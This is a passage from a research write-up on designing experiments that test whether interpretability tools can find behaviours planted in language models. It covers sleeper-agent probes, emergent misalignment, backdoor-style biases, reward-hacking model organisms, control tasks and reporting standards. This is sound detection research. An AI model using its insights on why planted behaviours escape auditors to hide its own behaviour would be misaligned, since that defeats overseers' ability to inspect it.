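The 95% confidence interval narrows even more, from about ±38 points with three behaviours to about ±9 with fifteen, because three behaviours also give a poor estimate of $\sigma_B$. If all three effects in the table varied this much, three behaviours would be enough to establish the effect of uniform data, but not those of rank or the readout. Each new behaviour needs its own data and a tested judge, though, so a compromise such as eight behaviours with two seeds may be more realistic.

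The evidence suggests that seeds matter less. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their seven OLMo cake models with two other orderings of the data, and in most cases the scores barely changed. The ranking of training methods, by contrast, often changed from one behaviour to another. The researchers caution that the cake facts were already hard to read, which left little room for the scores to vary.

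### Adding variance, location and interference

Three more conditions would let the experiment cover the remaining causes. Using hard or softened labels would vary how far the margin grows, putting adapters on one layer or several would vary location, and planting one concept or a thousand would vary interference. Six conditions with two settings each make 64 recipes. Training each recipe for three behaviours with five seeds would produce 960 models.

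A fractional design needs only 16 of those recipes, or 240 models. Researchers can choose the 16 so that each main effect can be separated from the other main effects and from any interaction between two conditions, but some of those interactions can't be separated from each other. For example, an apparent interaction between rank and data could instead be an interaction between two other conditions, and researchers would need more recipes to find out.

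### Controls on the reading method

A reading method can find a behaviour that isn't there, so researchers should also test it where there is nothing to find. The simplest case is the model before planting, which is why Anthropic ran its sleeper-agent probe on the Claude 2 base model. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests of sparse autoencoders, the untouched Gemma model scored above the noise threshold when the prompts were about the trigger's subject and there was no reference model to subtract. In that setting, a planted model's score above the threshold was therefore not evidence of a planted behaviour.

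The judge needs a test in both directions. Before scoring its own models, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked that its judge gave a published misaligned model a misalignment rate of at least 15%. The rate was 24%. Had it been below 15%, the researchers would have stopped before spending anything on fine-tuning, because the judge could not have shown a large reduction. The judge also found no misaligned answers among 400 from the original model. (By the usual rule of thumb, zero out of 400 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.)

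Another control is to score a model with the judge for a different behaviour. For example, Szablewski and colleagues checked how often the submarine judge would accept descriptions of models trained to prefer Italian food. For activation oracles at the earlier of two layers, the upper bounds on the false-match rate were between 2.7% and 6.4%. Almost all the false matches came from one prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines, which presumably produced military-sounding descriptions. At the later layer, the upper bound was zero. The researchers didn't swap the cake and Italian judges because those two behaviours shared context prompts.

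A noise threshold has to allow for the number of attempts. In the main test of sparse autoencoders, one of twelve models scored above a threshold that noise alone should exceed 5% of the time. If the models are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%.$$

The same applies to directions and layers. If random directions score 50% on average with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 1,000 will typically score about 66%. A method that tries many directions and reports the best one should be compared with the best of equally many random directions. If it also picks the best layer, the control should too.

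### Control tasks and selectivity

A labelled probe can score well because it has memorised something other than the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words and memorising what goes with them. They define

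$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task was no better evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

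Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which representation looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

The same could happen with planted and natural concepts. In a hypothetical comparison, a probe reads a planted concept with 96% accuracy and a natural one with 88%. A language model wrote the planted texts from a few templates, so the researchers give each template a random label as a control. The probe learns these labels with 81% accuracy for the planted texts and 62% for the more varied natural ones. The planted concept therefore has higher accuracy but lower selectivity (15 points against 26). If each template always occurs with the concept or always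 without it, the probe may only have learned to recognise templates.

Shuffling the real labels within each template is a more direct test of that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the equivalent for positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a state from the chain into another run will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and label but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

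Selectivity has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label, and the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting method was the least selective probe, which contradicted its other tests. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, which would require the probe to learn them equally well from any representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which requires less tuning of the probe.

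These objections are a reason not to treat selectivity as an absolute measure of what a model represents. It is still useful for checking whether planted concepts keep their advantage after accounting for the same probe's ability to memorise.

### Controls on the planted model

The models also need to be comparable, first of all in how strongly they show the behaviour, and the comparison needs to cover several levels of strength. If a tool finds every behaviour that appears in 80% of answers, comparing recipes at that level will show no difference, though there might be a large one at 20%. Szablewski and colleagues matched each behaviour at a single level and recommend repeating the comparison at several.

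Wang and colleagues provide a cheap way to do this. After training, they move the weights part of the way back to the original model,

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}},$$

so that one run yields a series of models. In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, the bias was as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$ and fell below the researchers' threshold only at 0.6 or less. At $q=0.8$ the weight change is 20% smaller, so equally strong behaviour doesn't imply equally large changes inside the model. This is another reason to compare models at intermediate levels, where the behaviour still responds to the size of the change.

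General ability is harder to match, and a comparison needs several measures of it. *your model organisms might be fried* reports that many model organisms follow instructions less well than their base models and have less coherent preferences, even when they keep their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), narrowly fine-tuned models contradicted themselves more often when asked the same thing repeatedly. Adding reasoning to three of the datasets helped but didn't fully restore consistency, and making the answers sound more like a chatbot's had no clear effect.

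Lost ability can make a planted representation either easier or harder to read, so there is no simple way to correct for it. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in models that answer medical questions, then applied a relative of the logit lens and counted the bias-related words it produced. Among models with a race bias, the count tended to be higher in those that had kept more medical accuracy ($\rho=0.49$), but among models with a gender bias, it tended to be lower in those that had kept more of their chat quality ($\rho=-0.40$).

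The third quantity to equalise is the size of the planted direction. Researchers can rescale it in recorded activations, as in the tests for variance and interference, without retraining the model.

### The matching trap

Matching can remove the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. Suppose uniform data make a behaviour easier to find mainly by producing a larger shift:

$$\text{uniform data}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{larger shift}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{easier to find}.$$

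If researchers compare only models with equal shifts, uniform data will appear to make little difference. To put hypothetical numbers on this, let the auditor's score be

$$20+10\,s+5\,u,$$

where $s$ is the size of the shift and $u$ is 1 for uniform data and 0 for varied data. If uniform data produce a shift of 5 and varied data a shift of 1, the scores are 75 and 30. Matching the shifts reduces this gap from 45 points to 5. The correct conclusion is that the shift accounts for 40 of the 45 points. Someone who saw only the matched comparison might conclude that uniform data are harmless.

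The 45 points are the full effect of choosing uniform data, which a benchmark designer needs to know. Holding the shift constant leaves an effect of 5 points, which helps to identify the mechanism.

Behaviour strength causes the same problem. If a recipe makes a behaviour stronger, and stronger behaviours are easier to find, matching models on strength removes part of the recipe's effect. Researchers usually want that, since a strong behaviour may be obvious without interpretability tools. But matching requires changing the training. To make the behaviour equally strong in two sets of cake models, Szablewski and colleagues trained one set on 2,688 preference pairs about cakes and the other on 13,504 pairs, half of them unrelated to cakes. The second set was trained on about 2.5 times as many pairs about cakes, which could have restored some of the trace that mixing in unrelated pairs was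 meant to remove.

Discarding models until the remaining ones match is even riskier. If uniform data usually damage general ability, the models trained on it that still pass an ability test will be exceptions, and whatever protected them may also affect how readable they are. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by changing the quantity directly, either by rescaling activations or by interpolating weights.

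Before running the experiment, the researchers should write down which quantities they expect the recipe to affect. They can hold constant anything the recipe doesn't affect, such as the base model and the auditor's budget. For quantities it does affect, they should report the result with and without matching.

### Planting in the original training data

Even a perfect factorial experiment on fine-tuned models only compares kinds of late, deliberate training. Researchers can get closer to natural behaviour by adding the behaviour to a model's original training data and repeating the training. This is possible for OLMo 2 1B because its developers published that data.

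Szablewski and colleagues did this for the model's preference-training stage, which uses 378,301 pairs of answers. They rewrote or added less than 2.5% of the pairs, for example by making the preferred answers to food questions favour Italian dishes. Activation oracles and steering usually found the resulting behaviours less often than those planted after training.

Part of the difference may come from the reference model. Models planted after training start from the finished chat model, so subtracting their starting point leaves mostly the planted behaviour. The integrated models start from a checkpoint before preference training, so the same subtraction leaves all the effects of preference training. A fairer reference is a sibling model that went through the same preference training with unaltered data. Szablewski and colleagues include a sibling comparison as a secondary test.

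One hypothesis is that behaviours are harder to find the earlier they enter training. To test this, researchers could insert the same texts during pre-training, during the first round of training on example conversations, during preference training and after all training has finished. Each version would then go through any remaining stages. Later training may weaken the behaviour, so behaviours inserted earlier would probably need more texts to end up equally strong.

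The main obstacle is the compute needed for pre-training. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each uses 20 million tokens, while a pre-training run might use 4 trillion, or 200,000 times as many. Restarting from a checkpoint 99% of the way through pre-training reduces the factor to 2,000, but by then the model has learned most of what it will learn. Full pre-training for three behaviours, five seeds and a sibling for each seed is realistic only for very small models.

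This design still leaves out some of what makes behaviours natural. Somebody chose a behaviour that fits in one sentence and wrote texts that consistently demonstrate it. A natural behaviour may come from many weak influences that nobody would group together, or from a reward that favours it without any demonstration. The reward-hacking models that discovered loopholes by themselves are closer to the reward case. The rewritten answers also came from another language model and may share a style that an auditor can detect.

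### What a benchmark report should state

Current reports leave out much of what readers need to judge how easy the cases were. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier projects on model organisms. All of them reported behaviour strength, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge and none a full measure of chat quality. Szablewski and colleagues propose behaviour strength as the minimum standard. A more useful report would also state:

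- how the researchers planted the behaviour, including the source and number of training texts, the share of unrelated text, the training objective, and which weights could change
- the measured stable rank of the update, the size of the average activation difference, and how much of the variance lies along the planted direction compared with natural ones
- how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger, and how often it appeared before planting (OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military questions)
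- how often an auditor finds the behaviour by chatting with the model
- general ability compared with the base model, including instruction-following and the quality of ordinary conversation
- what the auditor had access to, such as a reference model, labelled examples or prompts containing the trigger, and how many layers and directions the method tried
- the method's scores on the untouched model and with the wrong judge, and for probes the control-task accuracy
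- results for each behaviour separately, with the number of seeds

Readers could use these figures to tell when a high score probably reflects an easy case, but not to confirm that a model organism is realistic. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures of naturalness are proxies, and that developers could train models to score well on them without making the models any more like naturally trained ones.
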